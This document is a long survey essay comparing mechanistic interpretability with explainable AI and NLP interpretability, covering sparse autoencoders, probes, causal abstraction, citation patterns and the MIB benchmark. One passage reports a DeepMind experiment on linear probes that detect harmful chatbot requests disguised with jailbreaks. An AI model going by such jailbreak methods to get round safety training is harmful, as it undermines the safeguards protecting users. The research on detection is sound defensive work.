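The newer papers applied the method at a much larger scale. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on activations from 8 billion data points. Yun and colleagues learned fewer directions than the model had dimensions, according to Bricken and colleagues, so their dictionary could not have separated features in superposition.

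The newer papers also examined features one by one. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features and published examples of the text that activated each one. They found that features often split as the dictionary grows. The larger dictionaries have hundreds of features for the word "the", such as one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. The splitting may reflect how the model works, since a specific feature allows sharper predictions about the next word, or the penalty may be pushing the autoencoder toward features that are too narrow. The team had no reliable measure of a dictionary's quality and described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent.

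Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how interpretable features were, using a method from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A feature described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

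"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" (2023) compared the features a sparse autoencoder found in Pythia-70M, a small language model, with single neurons, random directions and the results of two older methods. These were principal component analysis and independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the activations are as far from normally distributed as possible. The sparse autoencoder did best in the early layers, but independent component analysis was about as good in layer 4, and in the final layer the autoencoder had almost no advantage. Independent component analysis was also fitted on less data, because it was slow to run.

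The causal experiments were the most distinctive addition. On the indirect-object task, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the coefficients of some features with their values from a sentence with a different name. They used ACDC to decide which features to replace first. They needed to change fewer autoencoder features than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the other sentence. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible.

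But a dictionary leaves out part of what the model represents. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's version raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. The trade-off between sparsity and accuracy was smooth, with no obvious best point. The researchers took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct decomposition.

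By the middle of 2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. That year, OpenAI researchers improved sparse autoencoders by replacing the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest coefficients and sets the others to 0. This controls sparsity directly and avoids the shrinkage described above. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had introduced the rule about a decade earlier, and Subramanian and colleagues used a variant of their autoencoder on word vectors in 2018. Bricken and colleagues had listed the rule under research on disentanglement, the literature Casper had recommended. This is one of the clearer cases where the older work would have helped sooner.

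### Comparisons with simpler methods

Finding features that look meaningful doesn't show that they are useful. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe sparse autoencoders as unsupervised probes and argue that they inherit the criticisms of probing, including the lack of causal evidence. In 2018, NLP researchers had tested probes on models with random weights. Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the same test to sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) and found automatic interpretability scores similar to those for trained transformers. Such scores therefore can't show on their own that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

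Bricken and colleagues compared their features mainly with neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues with other unsupervised methods. Neither comparison showed whether a sparse autoencoder would beat an ordinary linear probe at finding a concept researchers already had in mind. Several groups tested this in 2025.

In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger and Potts, compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, an openly available language model from Google. They took 500 concepts for each layer they tested from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and had a language model write text with and without each concept. In the detection test, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A simple method subtracts the average activation for text without the concept from the average for text with it, and uses the difference as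 a direction. It scored about 0.94, as did a linear probe. The autoencoder feature with the matching description scored about 0.70.

Much of this gap came from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled text to choose the feature that best separated the examples, the autoencoder scored above 0.9. This comparison is fairer in one way, because the simple methods also used labels, but it gives up the autoencoder's main advantage, which is that it doesn't need labels.

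The autoencoder did worse at steering. A language model graded each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and Wu and colleagues combined the three grades. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average. Adding the difference between the averages to the activations scored about 0.24, and steering with the autoencoder features scored less than 0.2.

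Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Belinkov (2025) showed that SAEs' weakness at steering came partly from choosing the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, they distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that affect the output. The same feature often doesn't do both well, which agrees with the results of amnesic probing. When they left out features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods.

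In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, including Nanda, tested probes on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. They made the task difficult by using few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. They expected autoencoder features to help under these conditions, because a probe that has to choose among a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn something irrelevant.

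For each dataset, the researchers chose the best of several ordinary methods, such as logistic regression, by its performance on held-out data. They then added probes on autoencoder features to the options and checked whether the final results improved, which measures what a researcher would gain from having the extra tool. The autoencoder probes did best on some datasets, but adding them gave no consistent improvement. The probes seemed promising for spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data, until the researchers got similar results with simple methods that didn't use an autoencoder.

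In a March 2025 progress update, Lewis Smith, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind report on their attempts to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. An ordinary linear probe detected them almost perfectly, even when users disguised them with jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training) that the probe had not seen in training. A single autoencoder feature did much worse. Probes that combined about 20 features could fit the training examples but coped less well with the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

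The benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues gives similar evidence on causal questions. In its tests of how well methods locate a variable inside a model, autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. The most successful method was the distributed version of interchange interventions, which learns its directions from a hypothesis about the task.

All of these tests used concepts that researchers chose in advance, and most gave the competing methods labelled examples, which favours probes. Belinkov's warning about choosing properties in advance doesn't apply to a sparse autoencoder, at least until someone chooses among its features. Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The defence is plausible, but it claims less for the method than researchers hoped in 2023, when Bricken and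 colleagues listed monitoring a network for particular features and changing its behaviour among the uses of a good dictionary.

Reference works now treat the older methods as the standard for comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders with principal component analysis, independent component analysis, non-negative factorisation and supervised methods. The failure modes it lists for sparse autoencoders include features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that change with the random starting point of training.

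### Concept research adopts the sparse autoencoder

Vision researchers who had worked on concepts also began to use sparse autoencoders. In *Discover-then-Name*, Sukrut Rao and colleagues (2024) trained one on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and used CLIP to name each direction the autoencoder found. They then built a classifier that bases its decisions on the named concepts. Such classifiers, called concept bottleneck models, are an established type of explainable AI and usually need someone to choose the concepts first.

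Fel, who had led the work on CRAFT, addressed the unstable dictionaries with colleagues in *Archetypal SAE* (2025). They found that autoencoders trained in the same way on similar data could learn very different directions from a vision model, a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat the directions as the model's own concepts. They borrowed an idea from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman published in 1994, and required each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. This made the dictionaries much more stable, and autoencoders with a slightly looser version of the rule rebuilt activations as accurately as the best existing ones.

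## The defence from different goals and stricter evidence

Mechanistic interpretability researchers can admit that many of their methods are old and still deny that they have reinvented explainable AI. They can argue that they ask a different question about a network and demand stronger evidence for the answer.

### Explaining one output or a general ability

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) presents the difference in goals as a history. Early researchers built models designed to be understandable, such as decision trees. As neural networks grew, others used methods such as Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP to explain why a model had made a particular decision. Once models such as GPT-3 could handle a wide range of new inputs, researchers began to ask how a model solves a whole class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues call this last kind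 of work mechanistic because they expect a network that generalises to reuse the same computations on many inputs.

They also say that we understand how a network makes decisions if we can use our knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it. A saliency map describes the network's response to one picture, so it can't meet this standard on its own. Olah turned to the weights for this reason.

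The same goal gives a reason to go beyond probes, because a network may solve a task in a way that nobody would think to look for. One small transformer learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) with a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Image models often recognise an elephant more by the texture of its hide than by its shape. A researcher who starts from a list of human concepts could miss both strategies, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend first splitting the network into parts, then forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and then testing them. Probing researchers already knew about this problem, but the proposal to start from the parts is a substantive response to it.

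In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that the difference in goals matters in practice. They describe explainable AI as a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers develop many methods, identify situations where someone needs an explanation, and match the methods to the situations. This often works. For example, LIME helps people judge which of two classifiers is better, and counterfactual explanations tell people which changes to their data would have led to a different decision.

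But Kästner and Crook think safety requires more. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, and to anticipate how a system will behave on the rest, people need to know how its parts work together. They can't learn this just by collecting the results of separate methods, because each method detects only one kind of information, just as an EEG records the brain's electrical activity but not its structure. Kästner and Crook therefore want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by coordinating many methods and revising their hypotheses as results come in.

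Defenders of mechanistic interpretability give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A map that highlighted the label would show that it mattered, but not why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's neurons found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and suggests when to expect others like it.

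Kästner and Crook concede, though, that what distinguishes mechanistic interpretability "is not the methods it uses" but how researchers coordinate them, and they expect mechanistic researchers to use existing XAI methods as tools. They answer the charge of reinvention by claiming novelty for the research programme rather than its methods. But researchers who use an old method for a new purpose should still credit its inventors, and they still need to know its weaknesses.

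### Which older work shares the goal

The argument from different goals separates mechanistic work from saliency research much better than from NLP interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists network dissection, a computer vision method that matches units in an image classifier to concepts, as early mechanistic work. It also includes probes if they find information that generalises across many inputs. Kästner and Crook count as mechanistic a 2020 study from the NLP tradition, in which Christopher Manning and colleagues examined the linguistic structure that language models learn.

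Other philosophers draw the boundary even more widely. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define the field by two commitments. Its researchers look for the causal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, and they mainly want scientific understanding for researchers and developers, not explanations for users. Williams and colleagues also apply the label to earlier work in NLP and computer vision, and "happily" extend it to older XAI research with similar aims. With this definition, the defence can show that some explainable AI had a different goal, but not that the mechanistic community's goal was new.

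Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies a theory from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience in which a mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that together they produce some phenomenon. To explain the phenomenon, researchers break the system into parts or functions, find out which parts perform which functions, and may then rebuild the mechanism as a model. Rabiza thinks this can uncover things that traditional XAI misses, but he accepts that saliency maps can help identify candidate parts in the first step, as long as researchers then check by intervention that the network uses the features the maps pick out. He sees mechanistic interpretability as a strategy within XAI and doesn't think the two compete.

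These accounts agree with Saphra and Wiegreffe's history, in which asking what algorithm a model uses was new in vision but not in language. In 2020, for example, Geiger, Richardson and Potts tested whether BERT follows a particular algorithm. They wanted to know how a model solves a class of problems, and they wrote for researchers, not for users who wanted to know about one output.

The main remaining difference between the mechanistic community and NLP interpretability is motivation. Many mechanistic researchers want to make advanced AI safer, and this affects what they look for, such as signs of deception. But a safety researcher and a linguist who train the same kind of probe on different labels are using the same method, and the earlier warnings about it apply to both.

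### The demand for causal evidence

Supporters of the evidence argument can point to the failure of some saliency maps. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers and computed the maps again. A map that shows what the network has learned should change, but some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that looked much the same. Olah chose the name "mechanistic interpretability" partly because some colleagues had lost faith in such maps.

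Olah and colleagues argued in the opening essay of the Circuits thread that claims about small circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. Kästner and Crook think the work on curve detectors met this standard. The circuit covers five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Olah's group tested whether the neurons responded only to certain curved objects by showing them artificial curves in different colours, both filled and unfilled. They then set the weights of a similar circuit by hand and found that it responded much like the original. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed.

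Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to define the stricter standard precisely. They argue that a network can generalise only by learning some of the structure in its training data, so its internal steps already explain its behaviour. Researchers can try to extract this explanation, and their account of it can be right or wrong. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

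A network could compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1, in at least two ways. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether at least one is 0, and output 1 if both checks succeed. Or it could check for "only A" and "only B", and output 1 if either check succeeds.

| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
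| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms are behaviourally faithful because they give the same answer in every row. Their intermediate values differ, so someone who could look inside the network might be able to tell which one it uses. LIME can't be used to tell them apart because it relies only on the network's inputs and outputs.

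This standard is stricter than the evidence behind most saliency maps, but not all XAI is correlational. LIME and occlusion both intervene on the input and observe the effect, though researchers learn about the inputs this way and not about the steps between input and output.

However, the mechanistic community can't claim this standard as its own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must contain information about the property, which a probe can show. The model must use that information, so its performance should fall when researchers remove it. And by patching the information in, researchers must be able to make the model respond to one input as if it were another. By 2020, NLP researchers had published experiments of all three kinds: probes, amnesic probing, and the swaps by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues.

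Some methods now called mechanistic don't meet the standard without further work. The logit lens only reads activations, and a sparse autoencoder only rewrites them. Sparse autoencoders have also had trouble with a version of a test that some saliency maps failed, which compares results from the trained network with results from a randomised one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this comparison for every finding.

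### When several explanations pass the same test

The evidence argument assumes that a causal test can pick out the algorithm a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could try nearly every explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then applied the two main strategies of mechanistic research to it.

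For the first strategy, they listed every subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for logic gates that each neuron in these circuits could be computing, such as "at least one" or "not both", given what the neurons feeding into it stood for. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

For the second strategy, they started from the two algorithms in the table. They swapped activations between inputs and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate values, which is the interchange intervention test of causal abstraction. Both algorithms scored perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to match them to the network.

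The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation with the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with the second. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

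These numbers may not apply directly to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an experimenter has very little evidence for telling one algorithm from another. The number of explanations fell when the same network had to learn several logic gates, at least up to four. Méloux and colleagues also tested the 85 circuits in isolation, so some might fail the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used. That objection doesn't apply to the second strategy, because its interchange interventions took place inside the full network. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently, but say that anyone who thinks they do should show why.

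One reply is that a network can have several good explanations. Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, just as biologists can study an organism, its cells or its molecules, depending on what they want to know. But Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation. The two XOR algorithms describe the same network at the same level but give different accounts of its intermediate steps.

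Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that it doesn't matter which of two explanations is true if both let people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for many purposes, but it weakens the original defence. Olah objected that saliency maps don't reveal the network's algorithm. If mechanistic researchers settle for any algorithm that predicts well, their advantage over older methods is only one of degree, and they would have to measure it.

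### Unstated assumptions

In statistics and economics, a causal effect is identified if the data and stated assumptions are enough to determine it. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that mechanistic papers rarely state such assumptions. For example, a researcher who patches an activation usually assumes that the patch doesn't open a route through the network that the model normally leaves unused. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that some patches do open such routes. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to recover the model's own features, but Leask and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

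Lin and Liu had two people code 30 mechanistic papers, and neither found a section devoted to identification assumptions in any of them. The coders also judged whether each paper used a score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify it. Nineteen papers did so when disagreements between the coders were resolved in the paper's favour, and 26 did when they were resolved against it. By the lower count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction did so, compared with two of the seven on activation patching.

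This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which can't show what the main text contains. They often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In a separate audit, Lin and Liu searched the main texts of ten papers. None had a section dedicated to its assumptions, but six discussed some of them. One person coded these ten papers, which Lin and Liu had chosen deliberately rather than at random.

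At least one of their judgements also seems too harsh. They say that Wang and colleagues offered no test that could have falsified their indirect-object circuit, but Wang and colleagues' completeness test could have done so, and the circuit partly failed it.

The audit also has no comparison group. It doesn't show whether papers on saliency maps or probes state their assumptions more often, so it can't show whether mechanistic evidence is stricter than the alternatives. It does support the view that using interventions doesn't by itself justify a causal claim. Mechanistic researchers themselves helped establish this, since Nanda co-authored both the patching study and the autoencoder study.

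The choice of replacement values causes further problems. Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness scores can favour the worse of two circuits. To check whether the search methods caused this, they took known circuits for 14 tasks and swapped some of their components for others, without using a search algorithm. Four of the circuits came from published studies of language models, and ten from small models that researchers had built to contain a known mechanism.

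In every task, Geng and colleagues found pairs of altered circuits in which the better-scoring circuit reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts. In the task of completing a year with a larger number, this happened in 4.4% of pairs when they replaced the activity outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they replaced it with zeros. Some altered circuits scored higher than the known mechanism while behaving less like the model.

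Intervening on a network's insides gives information that attributing its output to its inputs can't, but mechanistic interpretability and explainable AI both require researchers to choose a comparison and defend it. A score from Integrated Gradients, an explainable AI method, depends on the researcher's choice of baseline, and a circuit's faithfulness score depends on what replaces the rest of the network.

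### The pragmatic turn and an outside critique

Some mechanistic researchers have since changed their goal. In March 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. That December, they described a broader move away from ambitious reverse engineering of networks in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They wanted to choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try simple methods first.

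This change keeps the safety motive but makes the goals argument harder to use, because a pragmatic researcher has no reason to look for the algorithm if a probe solves the problem. It also means matching methods to particular needs, which Kästner and Crook called divide and conquer, the strategy they wanted mechanistic interpretability to go beyond. But it makes reinvention less likely, because a team that has to beat simple methods on a measurable task needs to know those methods. The original defence still fits the work of other researchers who want full explanations.

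In a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised both traditions as one programme. They counted saliency maps and sparse autoencoders among its disappointments, and argued that large neural networks are too complex to reduce to mechanisms people can follow. They preferred to start from a model's high-level representations, as did the 2023 paper on representation engineering that Hendrycks co-wrote.

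Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism because mechanisms, in the philosophical sense, exist at many levels, and nobody has to treat the lowest as the most real. This is a good answer to the claim that mechanistic research must work upward from single neurons, but it doesn't show that the explanations found so far are useful. It also widens the category again. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability, although Zou, Hendrycks and their co-authors offered it as an alternative. Hendrycks and Hiscott group saliency maps with circuits, even though Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish them.

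## Citation patterns, shared venues and shared benchmarks since 2022

Critics say that mechanistic researchers overlooked earlier work, a claim that citation counts could test. Several studies have counted papers or citations in interpretability research, but none seems to have counted citations between the mechanistic community and NLP interpretability. The existing counts show how large each area is and how someone could measure the gap between them.

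### What researchers have counted

Saphra counted the references in ICML 2020 papers and found far more citations of vision research than of language research. The count covers the whole conference, not just work on interpretability. It helps explain why a group that began with image classifiers might not have known about BlackboxNLP, but it predates the group's move to language models, so it can't show whether the group's members read the NLP work afterwards. The observation that popular guides begin their literature in 2021 or 2022 is more relevant, but Saphra and Wiegreffe support it with only three examples, two of them involving Nanda. Guides also influence what newcomers read, but they don't show what newcomers later cite.

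*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) describes a much larger collection, with 5,199 papers from before 2023. Most come from a search for titles and abstracts containing at least two of 20 phrases, such as "feature attribution" and "saliency", and the rest come from curated lists and the citations of papers already found. Explainability papers in computer science cite those in psychology more often than the reverse, while those in medicine cite those in computer science more often than the reverse. Of the ten computer science papers that explainability researchers in computer science cite most, seven introduce attribution methods, with LIME and SHAP at the top, and none is about language models.

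That could mean explainable AI also gave little attention to NLP interpretability, but the search may have caused the pattern. The 20 phrases don't include "probing", "circuit" or "mechanistic", so the collection probably misses many papers from both communities. Jacovi also compares whole sciences, and both communities belong to computer science, so citations between them appear as citations within a single field.

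Moshkovitz and colleagues measured topics instead of citations. They reported shares of 31% for concept-based explanation, 19% for mechanistic interpretability and 18% for feature attribution. These shares overlap, and the researchers suspect that many papers on sparse autoencoders count under the first two topics. Those two topics together therefore cover between 31% and 50% of the 617 papers. The researchers checked only 25 answers from the language model that sorted the papers, and such a small sample is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

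Publication counts also depend heavily on where people look. In Web of Science, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 3 publications on "mechanistic interpretability" from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. Over the same years, publications on "explainable artificial intelligence" rose from 934 to 1,963. But 19% of 617 is about 117 papers, from just three conferences in 2023 and 2024, while Web of Science listed 32 from all venues in those years. Keyword searches miss authors who don't use the label. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that in other databases these searches also return unrelated work, such as a study that combined machine learning with mechanistic models of brain tumours.

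*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a study of the divide. It examines whether interpretability research influences the rest of NLP. The dataset has 185,384 papers, made up of all papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, and the papers that these cite or that cite them. A classifier predicted the conference track of each added paper from its title and abstract. Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random one on machine translation.

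The work that critics accuse mechanistic researchers of missing was therefore well known within NLP. But Mosbach and colleagues treat interpretability as a single track, so their results don't show how often mechanistic papers cite NLP papers.

### What a study of the divide would have to count

A study of citations between the communities would first have to decide which papers belong to each. Sorting by keyword is easy, but NLP researchers now use the word "mechanistic" too. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by how the lead authors entered the field, which fits the history better but requires looking into people's backgrounds. The choice could change the result, because if a paper has "mechanistic" in its title and lead authors from NLP, its citations of older NLP work would count as citations between communities only if papers are sorted by keyword.

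The study would also need to include LessWrong posts and the articles of the two Circuits threads, which academic databases mostly leave out. Without them, it would miss most mechanistic research from before mid-2023, the period when the critics say the problem was worst.

Raw citation totals wouldn't be enough to show that mechanistic papers neglect earlier work. Suppose 10% of their citations go to NLP interpretability. That would suggest neglect if NLP researchers had written 40% of the earlier papers on the same topics, but not if they had written 10%. The comparison has to be topic by topic, because a paper on probing has much more NLP work to cite than one on image classifiers. It should also check whether NLP papers cite mechanistic work, since NLP researchers may have ignored work published as forum posts.

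A paper can cite a method in passing or build on it. Semantic Scholar, the database that Mosbach and colleagues used, labels citations by purpose and marks the highly influential ones. Counting these separately for each year since 2020 would show whether mechanistic interpretability researchers began to use older work or only to mention it. The counts would help assess whether they gave credit to that work, but would not measure how much effort the divide wasted.

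### Workshops, panels and joint papers

Meetings show contact between mechanistic and NLP interpretability researchers more clearly than citations do. Mechanistic researchers published mostly on forums until mid-2023, but some contact began earlier than that might suggest. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that established NLP interpretability researchers often spoke at meetings on mechanistic interpretability, such as an invitation-only workshop at MIT in 2023.

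That year Belinkov also publicly asked mechanistic researchers to submit their work to NLP venues. He noted that BlackboxNLP had been the largest NLP workshop for several years and that the main NLP conferences all had an interpretability track. He thought common conferences would help the community grow, even if people disagreed about methods. The 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop, held at EMNLP, invited mechanistic researchers to join a panel that discussed the divide. By then mechanistic researchers had begun to submit papers to general machine-learning conferences, but Nanda conceded on the panel that they had not made the same effort with specialised NLP venues that had similar aims.

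The first steps toward a shared venue came in 2024, when ICML hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability whose organisers included Nanda, Mor Geva, Lawrence Chan and Atticus Geiger. Chan had helped develop causal scrubbing, whose developers forgot to cite Geiger's work in 2022. Belinkov co-authored a paper at the workshop, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, which brought Integrated Gradients into circuit discovery. Also in 2024, David Bau of Northeastern University, Max Tegmark of MIT and others started the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop series.

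In January 2025, 29 researchers from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They included Geiger, Geva, Bau and the early critic Casper, but not Belinkov, Saphra or Wiegreffe. Staff at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, combined the contributors' views on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, and according to a note in the paper, the result doesn't necessarily represent any one author's opinion. The paper is therefore better evidence that the mechanistic community had opened up to some of its critics than that the two communities had agreed on a common agenda.

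### Why NLP researchers adopted the label

NLP researchers gradually began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe give mostly practical reasons. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, had granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. Students also wanted to work on it. Alexander Rush, who had worked on subnetwork probing, observed that it was among the topics that most excited incoming doctoral students. Many newcomers arrived through MATS, an AI safety training programme running since 2021, and some universities had student societies that discussed the subject over free meals. The label also let NLP researchers show that they were taking part in the wider discussion of the subject.

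This is an insider's account, written partly in jest and without interviews or figures on hiring. A less strategic explanation is that many NLP researchers already intervened on the insides of models, so the word "mechanistic" described their work accurately. Jacob Andreas remarked in 2024 that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to lie mainly in the authors' social networks. People who thought so had little reason to avoid the more popular name.

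Changes of title and funding fit both explanations. Geiger's group put "mechanistic interpretability" in the title of its paper on the theory of causal abstraction. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* appears in the reference list of *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) as a survey of "mechanistic interpretability for NLP". Belinkov, who had complained in 2023 about missing citations, received money from Open Philanthropy, one of the charities that Saphra and Wiegreffe name, for work on a mechanistic benchmark. But he was already studying mechanisms in 2020, when he co-wrote the study of causal mediation in GPT-2.

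Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that the arrangement may not last. Some people in the alignment community doubt that interpretability will reduce the risks they worry about, and if that view spreads, researchers and money could leave the field.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, the benchmark Belinkov worked on, is the most substantial joint product so far. Mueller and colleagues published it in April 2025 because researchers usually tested a new method on one or two tasks with measures they chose themselves, which made it hard to tell whether the method was better than older ones. The 23 authors include Wiegreffe, Geiger and Bau, and they thank Nanda for early feedback.

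The benchmark's tasks are the indirect-object task, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, choosing the colour of an object that the question has already named, and answering school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-2 small scores 92% on the indirect-object sentences and less than 10% on the other tasks, so the benchmark uses it only for those sentences. Part of the test data is private, which stops researchers from tuning their methods to it.

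#### Finding circuits

In the circuit track, a method has to rank a model's components or connections by importance. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to the whole network, replaces the activations everywhere else with those from a contrasting prompt, and calculates the faithfulness of each circuit:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer to the contrasting prompt, and "empty" means that every component takes its replacement value. A circuit that behaves like the empty network scores 0, and one that matches the model scores 1. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that reduce m, such as the heads that lower the logit of the correct name.

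Researchers had used "faithfulness" both for finding the parts of a model that help it do a task and for finding all the parts that affect how it does the task. Mueller and colleagues gave each aim its own measure. The performance ratio, for the first aim, is the area under the curve of faithfulness (f) against circuit size, and higher is better. The model distance, for the second, is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better.

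Suppose method A's circuits score 0.5 until they contain half of the network's connections, and 1 after that. Its performance ratio is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and its model distance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If method B's circuits score 1.5 over the first half and 1 after that, its performance ratio is 1.25, but its model distance is also 0.25. Method B's smaller circuits do the task better than the model, but on average its circuits' scores are as far from the model's as method A's are.

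The table gives the model distance for some of the methods on three combinations of task and model. The last column uses a model that researchers trained to contain a known circuit, and shows how well each method separates the circuit's connections from the others. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen 2.5 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
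|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| The same with Integrated Gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| The same with Integrated Gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

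Averaged over all tasks, the version with Integrated Gradients on inputs did best on both measures, although other methods sometimes beat it. That version combines a mechanistic method from 2023 with an explainable AI method from 2017. Learned masks, which descend from pruning and earlier NLP work, came close but took much more memory. Information flow routes, which compare activations without any intervention, usually did worse than the attribution methods but better than chance.

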